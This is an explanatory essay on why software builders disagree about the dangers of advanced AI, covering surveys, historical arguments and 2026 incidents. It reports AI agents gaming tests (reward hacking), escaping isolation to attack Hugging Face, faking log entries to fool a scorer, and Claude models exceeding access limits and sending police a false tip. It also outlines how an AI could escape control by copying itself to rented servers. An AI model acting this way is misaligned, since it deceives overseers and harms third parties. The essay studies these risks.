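# Why some people who build software see AI as a pressing danger and others do not

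## Who the practitioners are and what they may be worried about

Practitioners, meaning people who build or research software or artificial intelligence (AI) systems, disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Some think it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. Others think it is an ordinary technology with ordinary problems, and many of them have much the same training as the people who are frightened.

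Surveys of practitioners can look contradictory. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something about as bad, at roughly 5%. Yet when *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers in mid-2024 to name their biggest worry, only about 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

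Both results could be true of the same person. Someone may put the odds of a catastrophe at one in twenty and still worry more about fraud, because a scammer has already emptied a relative's bank account. Some, but not all, of the apparent disagreement among practitioners comes from mixing up different groups, dangers and ways of measuring worry.

### The groups

Software developers in general are by far the largest group. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) estimates that there are 48.4 million worldwide. Many of them maintain payroll systems, websites or phone apps, and meet AI mainly as a tool that writes code for them. Most evidence about their opinions comes from very large polls with non-random samples. The *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Stack Overflow recruits mainly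 through its own website, blog and email list, so regular visitors are more likely to take part, as the notes to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) point out. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), based on 24,534 answers, has a similar weakness. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, weighted the answers by geography, employment and programming language, but could not rule out that its own customers were more likely to reply.

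These polls are mostly about using AI at work. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but there was considerable distrust of the output, according to Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* (2025). Distrust of generated code is very weak evidence of whether a developer expects a catastrophe.

AI engineers are software engineers who build products on top of AI models, usually models that another company has trained. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presented the results of an annual survey with 1,048 respondents. According to slides published by the conference organiser, AI Engineer (2026), 23% of respondents were founders or chief technology officers, 19% had the job title "AI engineer", and only 4% were research scientists or research engineers. Many have long experience in software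 but are new to AI. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (Amplify Partners, 2026), the written version of the same survey from the investment firm that runs it, found that 51% of those with ten or more years in software had three years or less in AI. People who cite this sample as the view of "AI experts" are therefore citing skilled builders, few of whom do research and a good number of whom have a company that depends on the technology.

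AI researchers publish papers, and most of those who answer surveys work in universities. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 people, of whom 77% worked in a university or research organisation and 71% had a PhD. They recruited people who had posted papers in AI-related categories of an online repository, which brought in scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. So an "AI researcher" may design new kinds of neural network, or may use an existing one to count cells under a microscope. Grace and colleagues invited only people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals.

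When many readers hear "the people building AI", they think of staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These staff are hard to identify in the data. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers in firms with researchers in universities, but the "firms" category groups people who train frontier models with people who tune fraud detectors for banks.

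Safety researchers work on preventing harm from AI, often catastrophic harm. There are perhaps a thousand of them worldwide, and surveys include very few of them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, split 111 respondents by occupation. About ten (9.3%) were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

These groups overlap. A person who publishes safety research at a frontier lab belongs to three of them. Still, survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a group of forecasters. Epoch AI describes them, admitting that it oversimplifies, as junior AI professionals with views fairly common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to "extremely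 bad" outcomes such as human extinction. On a very similar question, 38% of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a chance of 10% or more.

### The dangers

Practitioners who say they are worried about AI may be worried about quite different things. Some worry about present harms, meaning damage from systems already in use. Among O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, 8.8% worried most about misinformation, 7.1% about jobs, 4.5% about bias and 4.0% about privacy. When Yaron asked AI engineers about the bad effects of AI on their organisations, 29% picked the erosion of technical skill, 28% the burden of reviewing so much generated code and 22% brittle codebases.

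Deliberate misuse means using AI to cause harm on purpose. It was the largest single category in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, at 10.6%. It ranges from cloning a voice for fraud to engineering a virus, so two people who both name misuse may imagine damage that differs by many orders of magnitude.

In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, a hospital's software might miss a tumour, or an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself, such as editing files or sending email) might wipe a company's database. People remain in charge throughout, and once they notice the fault, they can repair it or withdraw the system.

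Loss of control means that an AI system keeps acting against its operators' wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Programmers also use the phrase for something much milder. According to JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers' fears about AI "center on losing control", but the passage is about AI in coding and does not mention machines that resist shutdown. The neighbouring concerns are code quality, security and developers' sense of their own competence.

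More than one of these routes could lead to extinction. Misuse could cause it through an engineered virus. Loss of control might also end in extinction, or it might leave everyone alive but unable to direct what happens, which is why Grace and colleagues worded their question to include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". These categories overlap enough that researchers sorting survey answers have to choose how to group them. O'Donovan and colleagues counted existential risk (3.4%), "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) as three separate worries, but other researchers might have combined some of those answers.

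The label "AI safety" adds to the confusion because people use it differently. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field should include every effort to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, but documents that people in the field often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. An engineer who works on making a hiring tool fairer may therefore say they don't work on safety.

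### Three ideas behind the fear of losing control

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. A chess program is not AGI, but a system that could take over a colleague's job would be, whether the colleague was an accountant, a chemist or a translator. Surveys differ in what they ask about, which affects what their results mean. Field told respondents to think of systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", which is well above parity with people. Grace and colleagues avoided the term and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. O’Donovan and colleagues gave no definition, so the 51% of their respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable may have had different systems in mind. Yaron asked whether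 a leading lab will *declare* AGI within five years, so the 67% who said yes were forecasting an announcement.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. For example, a coding agent told to make all the tests pass might delete the ones that fail, which follows the instruction but not the programmer's intent. Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the problem for their respondents. In it, an advanced system carries out the literal request even when the person who made it wanted something else.

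Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. For example, an agent that schedules cargo ships and one that searches for a better battery material would both get further with more computing power and more access to other systems, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off halfway. On this argument, a capable enough agent would tend to resist shutdown because it needs to keep running to finish its task, even without any hatred or fear of death. Practitioners dispute how far the reasoning applies to the systems that companies actually build.

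### Four measures of concern

Suppose an engineer at a small company that sells a customer-service agent thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Practitioners call this estimate her "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. By this measure she is very concerned. Published estimates range from 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, given by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Field cites both. These numbers look more exact than they are, because people seldom specify the event or the deadline.

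When asked what worries her most about AI, though, the same engineer says voice-cloning fraud. This question measures how she ranks existential risk against other risks, including some she reads about every week. She may rank them by how likely they are, how soon the harm will come, or whether she can do anything about them. The question also allows only one answer, so it doesn't show what she would rank second.

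Policy views are a third measure. She would like independent testers to examine the most powerful models before release, but she opposes a pause in AI development because she thinks less careful companies would ignore it. Someone else with the same 10% estimate might want an immediate halt, since people's views on policy also depend a good deal on what they expect it to achieve and how much they hope to gain from AI in the meantime.

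Actions such as changing jobs, turning down an offer or giving money require some sacrifice, so in one way they are better evidence of what people believe than survey answers. But they are hard to interpret. An engineer who is worried about AI may keep working on a customer-service agent because she has a mortgage. One person joins a frontier lab because the danger seems remote, and another joins the same lab because it seems close and they want to influence what happens. A colleague who puts the risk at 1% might quit to do safety research because they think a 1% chance of everyone dying is high enough to justify the move.

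Measures of concern also diverge in real samples. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. But respondents were split on what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, with 38% choosing faster than the current speed, 35% slower and 27% no change. While 54% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. The researchers put many of these questions to random subsets of respondents, so the figures show how the measures diverge across the sample, but not how often they diverge within one person's views.

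### Trained models and written programs

Much of the argument over whether people can keep AI under control depends on how engineers make it. In an ordinary program, somebody has written each instruction. A bank's software might include a rule that a cash machine must refuse any withdrawal larger than the balance. If the machine pays out anyway, an engineer can look for the faulty line, change it and test the result. Large programs also behave in unexpected ways, and nobody can keep all of one in mind, but in principle a person can trace what the program does back to instructions that people wrote.

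Engineers write the procedure that trains a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, but they don't write the rules inside it. The procedure feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, and compares the prediction with what came next. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, typically billions of them, to make the right continuation slightly more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In a later stage, people or other AI systems compare the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. The result is a vast table of numbers that produces useful behaviour but contains no line that reads "be polite" or "refuse to help with a weapon".

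If the chatbot misstates the bank's overdraft policy, the engineer has no faulty line of code to correct. She can add a written instruction, filter the answers, or train the model further on better examples, and then test whether the fault is gone and whether anything else has changed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that developers judge a model's safety largely by watching how it behaves in different settings, including some where testers pose as ill-intentioned users. Many researchers doubt that such evidence will be enough for more autonomous systems, partly because a model might deceive its testers. Interpretability researchers try to get around this problem by using the model's intermediate calculations to work out how it turns an input into an output.

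AI researchers know this limitation well. Only 20% of those Grace and colleagues asked thought users in 2028 would more likely than not be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. One respondent in O'Donovan and colleagues' study complained that "we still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI".

A finished product, however, is nearly always a trained model inside a good deal of written software, which determines what information the model receives and which actions it may take. AI engineers spend much of their time on that software, where the old methods work. The controls they most often reported to Yaron were human approval of an agent's actions and limits on its permissions, both of which an engineer can write down and check. But 89% of those building with agents now let them change data as well as read it, and about two-thirds named invented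 facts or lost context as their greatest frustration. A permission check does not prevent an agent from misunderstanding a file it is allowed to edit.

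## Why some practitioners think advanced AI is dangerous

Practitioners who fear advanced AI often start from things any programmer has seen. A program does what somebody wrote, even when they meant something else, and large systems go into service with faults. These practitioners worry about what happens when such a system is more capable than the people looking after it, acts faster than they do, and has access to things that matter. The argument is much older than chatbots, and some of its early proponents knew computers very well.

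### Getting what was asked for

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared automatic machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", for example, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener also described a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, its purpose had better be "the purpose which we really desire".

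The machine in the bottle factory has the wrong target, and the owner finds out too late. A wrong target does little harm if somebody notices and stops the machine in time, which is why so much of the later argument is about correction.

A coding agent that is rewarded for passing tests can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a payroll program fails 20 of its 100 automated tests. Developers train the agent by reinforcement learning, which scores many attempts and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more common. The score is the number of tests that pass at the end. If the agent tries to fix the program, it repairs 14 of the 20 faults and scores 94. If it rewrites the 20 failing tests so that they always pass, it scores 100, but all 20 faults remain in the program.

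Suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts and stumbles on the second method in only ten of them. The average score is 94.06. A common form of training compares each attempt with the average, so the 990 honest attempts are 0.06 below it and the ten cheating ones are 5.94 above. Training therefore makes cheating more likely, and over many rounds cheating can become the agent's usual method. This can happen whenever the score differs from what the developers wanted and the agent is skilled enough to find the difference, even if nobody told it to cheat and it has no ill will.

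The developers could have reviewers look for tampering and score it zero. If the reviewers catch a fraction *p* of the cheating attempts, cheating scores 100 × (1 − *p*) on average while honest work still scores 94, so honest work does better once they catch more than 6% of attempts. But if the remaining faults are so hard that honest work repairs none of them, honest work scores only 80, and the reviewers have to catch more than 20%. The penalty also applies only to tampering they notice, so training favours the kinds they are worst at spotting.

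Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and there is some evidence that a model that learns it may also misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model in coding environments used to develop its Claude models. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. The result is good evidence that the problem can spread, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in products, since it comes from only one experimental model.

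### Faults that testing cannot reach

Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its designers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to teach it "would probably see humanity already wiped out". If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country.

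Twenty-five years later, the software engineer David Parnas faced a real proposal of this kind. President Reagan had called in 1983 for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and the organisation in charge of it convened a panel on the computing it would need. Parnas resigned from the panel and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He thought nobody would ever have good grounds to trust the system's software. He had no objection to defence work as such, and his more than 20 years of research in software engineering included more than eight on software for military aircraft.

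His argument begins with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a typical mechanical or electrical system, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. Engineers who keep every component within its normal range can use mathematics to rule out surprises. Software, by contrast, has an enormous number of distinct states, and a tiny difference between two of them can change the result completely. Nobody can test every state, and even in well-organised programs the parts interact in more ways than a person can keep track of.

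Most software works anyway because programming is, in Parnas's words, "a trial and error craft". Teams spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it. They release it when the rate of new errors falls to a level managers accept, and then they keep repairing it. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

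Missile defence software could not be tested realistically short of a nuclear attack, and the war would be over before anyone could debug it. The attacker would also choose decoys and tactics that the designers had not foreseen. Mathematical proof could not solve these problems, since the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Computers can check far longer proofs today, but his other objection still applies. A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

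Other experts disagreed. The Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), by a panel from industry, government and universities, concluded that the necessary software was feasible. Nobody found out who was right, because the United States never built the full system.

Practitioners who worry about advanced AI see a similar gap in testing. They most want to know how a system behaves when it could get away with acting against its operators. Developers can simulate that situation, but a capable system may be able to recognise the simulation, and giving it a real opportunity means running the risk they wanted to measure. The comparison with missile defence is imperfect because a missile shield would have sat idle until the day it was needed, whereas AI companies release models to huge numbers of people and learn about faults constantly.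 The comparison holds only if the critical situation is very different from everyday use, for instance because the system is far more capable by then or has far more access. The case against AI also depends on the claim that the faulty system would cause the harm itself, whereas when a shield fails, the missiles do the damage.

Bill Joy wrote much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and co-founded Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he expected computing power to reach the human level in about 30 years and thought he might be building tools for the technology that replaces our species. His pessimism came mainly from his own work. He had struggled his entire career "to build reliable software systems", and he doubted that this future would go as well as others imagined because "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". He most feared technology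 that copies itself. Runaway copying in a computer network takes down the network at worst, but engineered organisms or microscopic machines could copy themselves out of control in the physical world.

Joy took these worries to Danny Hillis, another eminent computer designer, who had co-founded a supercomputer company and whose technical knowledge Joy respected more than anyone's. They discussed the books over dinner, but Hillis disagreed with him, replying that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy's record as a forecaster is mixed. He thought the breakthrough needed for machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule was quite likely within 20 years, and such machines have not arrived. But his point about unreliable software doesn't depend on that prediction.

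### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Parnas distrusted the AI of his day even more than ordinary software. Its developers wrote down experts' rules of thumb and added another rule whenever they found a case that the old ones missed. The resulting programs were so poorly understood, he wrote, that "One never knows when the program will fail." A person could at least read the rules, but an engineer can't do that with a trained model, which consists of billions of numbers.

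A developer can train a model until a fault stops appearing, but she usually can't find the cause, so she doesn't know whether she has removed it or only hidden its effects. Suppose the developers of the payroll agent train it until their reviewers find no more tampering. The agent may now repair programs without tampering, or it may tamper only where the reviewers don't look, and it would pass their reviews either way. Interpretability researchers hope to tell such cases apart, but these developers can only observe the agent's behaviour.

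Wiener saw the beginnings of this in a program that played checkers. The program used past games to adjust how much weight it gave to different features of the board, and after 10 to 20 hours of training it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought this refuted the many people at the time who believed that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody has put in, and who concluded that machines would always remain under control. In his view, people might eventually understand any machine they had built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task.

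### Machines that design machines

The fear that AI could improve faster than people can correct it goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British mathematician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", as quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

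The quotation often stops there. As Gizmodo points out, the original sentence adds a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He saw a danger in the machine but a greater one in doing without it, so he belongs only partly to the worried side. Wiener had already given a reason to doubt that Good's condition would be easy to meet. He observed that slave owners wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

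Good's reasoning does not determine how fast the explosion would be. Suppose the first round of design takes a year and each new machine halves the time needed for the next. The rounds take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the total stays under 24 months however many there are. But improvements may also get harder to find. If this added difficulty cancels out the machines' greater ability, every round still takes a year and progress is steady rather than explosive.

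The speed at which AI improves matters for safety mainly in comparison with the speed at which people can correct its faults. Suppose a company needs six months to find, understand and repair a fault in a model. If a new model comes out once a year, the repair is ready before the next one. If AI systems do the design work and a new model comes out every two months, three more models will have come out by the time the repair is ready, all designed with help from a faulty system and perhaps with the same fault. Practitioners disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research today, but this argument is about what would happen if AI came to do most of that research.

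People who share many technical worries can still reach different conclusions because they disagree about how quickly AI will advance. An engineer may accept that models exploit badly chosen scores, that tests miss things and that nobody can read the trained model, and still expect nothing worse than expensive accidents. To expect extinction or a permanent loss of control, she also has to believe that AI systems will become capable of irreversible damage before people can correct them.

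### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

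The episode resembles the payroll example. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible exercise by mistake, so they could not succeed honestly. They broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They expected it to check whether they had solved each exercise in the intended way and were looking for a way around that check, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it.

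The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in. METR attributes this to the agents' belief that the group's research into cheating would be useful, and to a general inclination to help their peers.

The investigation bears on whether people can understand what such systems are doing. At least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, though the investigators could not rule out subtler fakes they had missed. The agents showed no similar interest in disguising their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't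 necessarily logged?" The investigators could therefore read much of what the agents were doing, more than the argument about unreadable models might suggest. But there was so much text that they had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. The agents collected passwords and access because these were useful, much as the theory predicts. But some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, and several crashed or ended their own runs while gathering information for the group. This counts against the view that every capable agent will protect itself. The theory, however, implies only that an agent has reason to keep running when its goal depends on it, and these agents were apparently working for the group as well as for themselves.

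Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in incidents it had disclosed in July and September. The company was assessing its own models, though it also published the cases itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The test environment was supposed to contain the models, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left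 it connected to the internet.

These cases are strong evidence that current models sometimes take harmful actions nobody asked for, even when they can recognise that the actions are wrong. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing score on an exercise, and the attack faded when many of their runs ended and Hugging Face cut off their access. A forecast of extinction depends heavily on whether the agents would have done something worse, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, and how training had produced it, but METR did not examine these questions.

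### Whether trial and error is enough

Many engineers would say this is all normal. New systems have bugs, people find and fix them, and the next version is better. Parnas himself thought software becomes reliable only in this way. The incidents of 2026 fit the pattern reasonably well, since people found the faults before they had done lasting damage on a large scale, and the companies now know much more about them.

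Worried practitioners reply that trial and error works only if the early failures are survivable and visible. If a payroll program underpays everyone on Friday, the company can correct the error on Monday. If Wiener's machine for launching nuclear weapons made an error, nobody would be left to correct it. The failures of 2026 were survivable, but even minor ones could go unnoticed for quite a while by the people they affected. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model's assignment was to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

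The attack on Hugging Face also had a precursor. METR relays OpenAI's account that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. Either nobody at the company noticed in time, or somebody did and the response was inadequate. An early failure helps prevent a larger one only if people notice it, understand what it could lead to, and act in time.

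In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Sceptics can fairly doubt this, since failures have been frequent so far and companies have published some of them in detail. If capability grows gradually and failures grow with it, developers will get many more chances to learn. Worried practitioners point to the payroll agent, whose developers penalised the tampering they could see and left the rest in place. If other developers do the same, a fall in incidents could mean that the models have improved, or that they have become better at hiding what they do. The agents of July 2026 left their reasoning in plain words that investigators could read, but it is unclear whether more capable agents would.

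## Why others think AI will remain a controllable tool

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has "zero concerns" about incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks such incidents are totally preventable and isn't worried at all about AI wiping out humanity.

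Security practitioners and much of the tech world outside AI blamed the attack on companies that had skipped basic precautions, according to the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, compares OpenAI's experiment to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the motorway and hoping that one of them wins a navigation contest. He points out that millions of developers use similar agents every day with few problems.

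People who see AI as a "controllable tool", a label from Field's survey, make at least four claims. They say that AI has no drives of its own, that people can switch it off, that society adopts it slowly enough to correct its faults, and that current methods will not produce AGI. Someone can accept one and reject the others. LeCun relies heavily on the last. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the fullest statement of the position, don't need it, because they expect AI to keep becoming more capable and still think people can stay in charge.

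### Machines without motives

METR's findings only partly support LeCun's account of the attack, since the agents knew it was outside their assignment. But they were just trying to get a passing score, which fits the view that AI systems have no ambitions of their own.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued at a web conference in Zagreb that an intelligent machine would not necessarily be ambitious. The text of his talk, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), attacks the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, and about half of it concerns the culture around the idea of superintelligence. Cegłowski said the smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft, so he saw no reason to assume that an intelligent machine would want to improve itself or conquer anything. He also thought that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a machine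 built to make paper clips might spend its time writing poems about them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, answered Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argued that a complex mind does not need complex goals, since a corporation that maximises its value has a simple goal and very elaborate plans. A system that ranks its options by how many paper clips each will produce will choose a paper-clip factory over poetry, however good the case for poetry. MIRI accepted part of Cegłowski's argument about his lazy roommate, since people clearly aren't maximisers and engineers might be able to build machines with similarly limited ambitions. But they would have to do it deliberately, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness" and customers pay for systems that do more.

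An AI system's lack of motives is limited reassurance, because a system can cause harm without them. A payroll agent with no ambitions could still rewrite failing tests to raise its score and leave employees underpaid, whether or not its pursuit of the score counts as a "drive."

### The off switch and other controls

Grady Booch, a software engineer who helped create a standard notation for designing programs, said of AI systems in a 2016 TED talk that "we can always unplug them". Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would have no body, so it would have to persuade people to help it, and intelligence would not guarantee that it succeeded. As examples, he said that Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded his cat to get into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to massacre emus in the 1930s because the birds scattered.

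MIRI replied that an internet connection is enough, because a program can use it to open an email account, hire freelancers, rent computers and copy its own code to them. People are also easier than cats to persuade, employ or blackmail. As for the emus, MIRI argued that repeated contests favour the side that adapts, as people did when they went from fighting rats with clubs and cats to using traps, poison and birth control.

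The attack on Hugging Face gives each side some evidence. AI agents without bodies broke into another company's systems, much as MIRI said they could. People successfully shut them out, but only after discovering the break-in.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the controls engineers already use on other complex systems. Auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitors alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers halt it once it crosses a threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, each component can access only what it needs for its task. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on any single control, and they don't want a person to approve every action. That person would either approve actions without checking them or slow the product so much that a less careful competitor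 wins.

Least privilege would help developers control the payroll agent even if it isn't aligned. If they let it read the tests but not edit them, it can't cheat by rewriting them, whatever its training has taught it. But it could still make the payroll program recognise the test cases and return the expected answers, leaving the faults in place for real employees. The developers could stop that by keeping some tests secret, but they would first have to anticipate the problem or catch the agent cheating. Practitioners who trust control expect that engineers will usually do one or the other.

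### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps. First, more capable systems gain more power, meaning the ability to change their environment. Then people lose control of those systems. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, hoping that a very powerful system will at least pursue the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems can access and do. In their 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthrough.

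They are optimistic partly because they compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people working unaided. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have made them vastly more powerful. They see AI as another such tool. Cegłowski made a similar point about civilisation, saying that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries before they could make chips again. MIRI thought this argument supported the opposite conclusion, because software can share what it learns and copy itself onto new hardware at once, and a single rack of servers could hold the equivalent of several villages of Einsteins.

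Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the word "intelligence", as Cegłowski did, arguing that nobody has shown it to be a single quantity that can keep increasing. MIRI thought the word mattered little. It argued that whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines also makes them better at particle physics and medicine, although evolution selected for none of these, and that a machine with more of that general ability would have an advantage in many fields at once.

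Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled teams with simple tools are already close to the limit in forecasting, because so much of the remaining uncertainty is chance. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, replied that evolution never selected for accurate forecasts and that there is no reason to think people have reached the limit. The prediction about persuasion matters more for safety, because many of the controls on the list end with a person's decision, and an AI that could persuade that person would weaken all of them.

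*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the true risk is nil. On this view, misalignment resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, and more observation would not reduce it to zero. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objects to separating off speculative risks and then giving them low priority. The objection seems fair, because astronomers had seven years to take their measurements, and it isn't clear that AI researchers will get their answer before they need it.

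### Time to correct mistakes

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, most of the benefits and harms of AI come when people use it rather than when a company invents it. They distinguish inventing a method from developing it into products, people deciding to adopt those products, and the wider changes in firms and laws that let a technology spread. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to redesign buildings around production lines and train workers differently. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

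Safety concerns also slow the development and adoption of AI. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, developed a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they have spotted the sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they could not learn by crashing millions of times, whereas AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned to play superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself.

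Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution would stop a dangerously literal machine. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had real power, but they regard this as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a system from the inside and that better AI also improves the detection of deception. Parnas's objection to missile defence applies here too, because errands don't test how a system would behave once it had real power.

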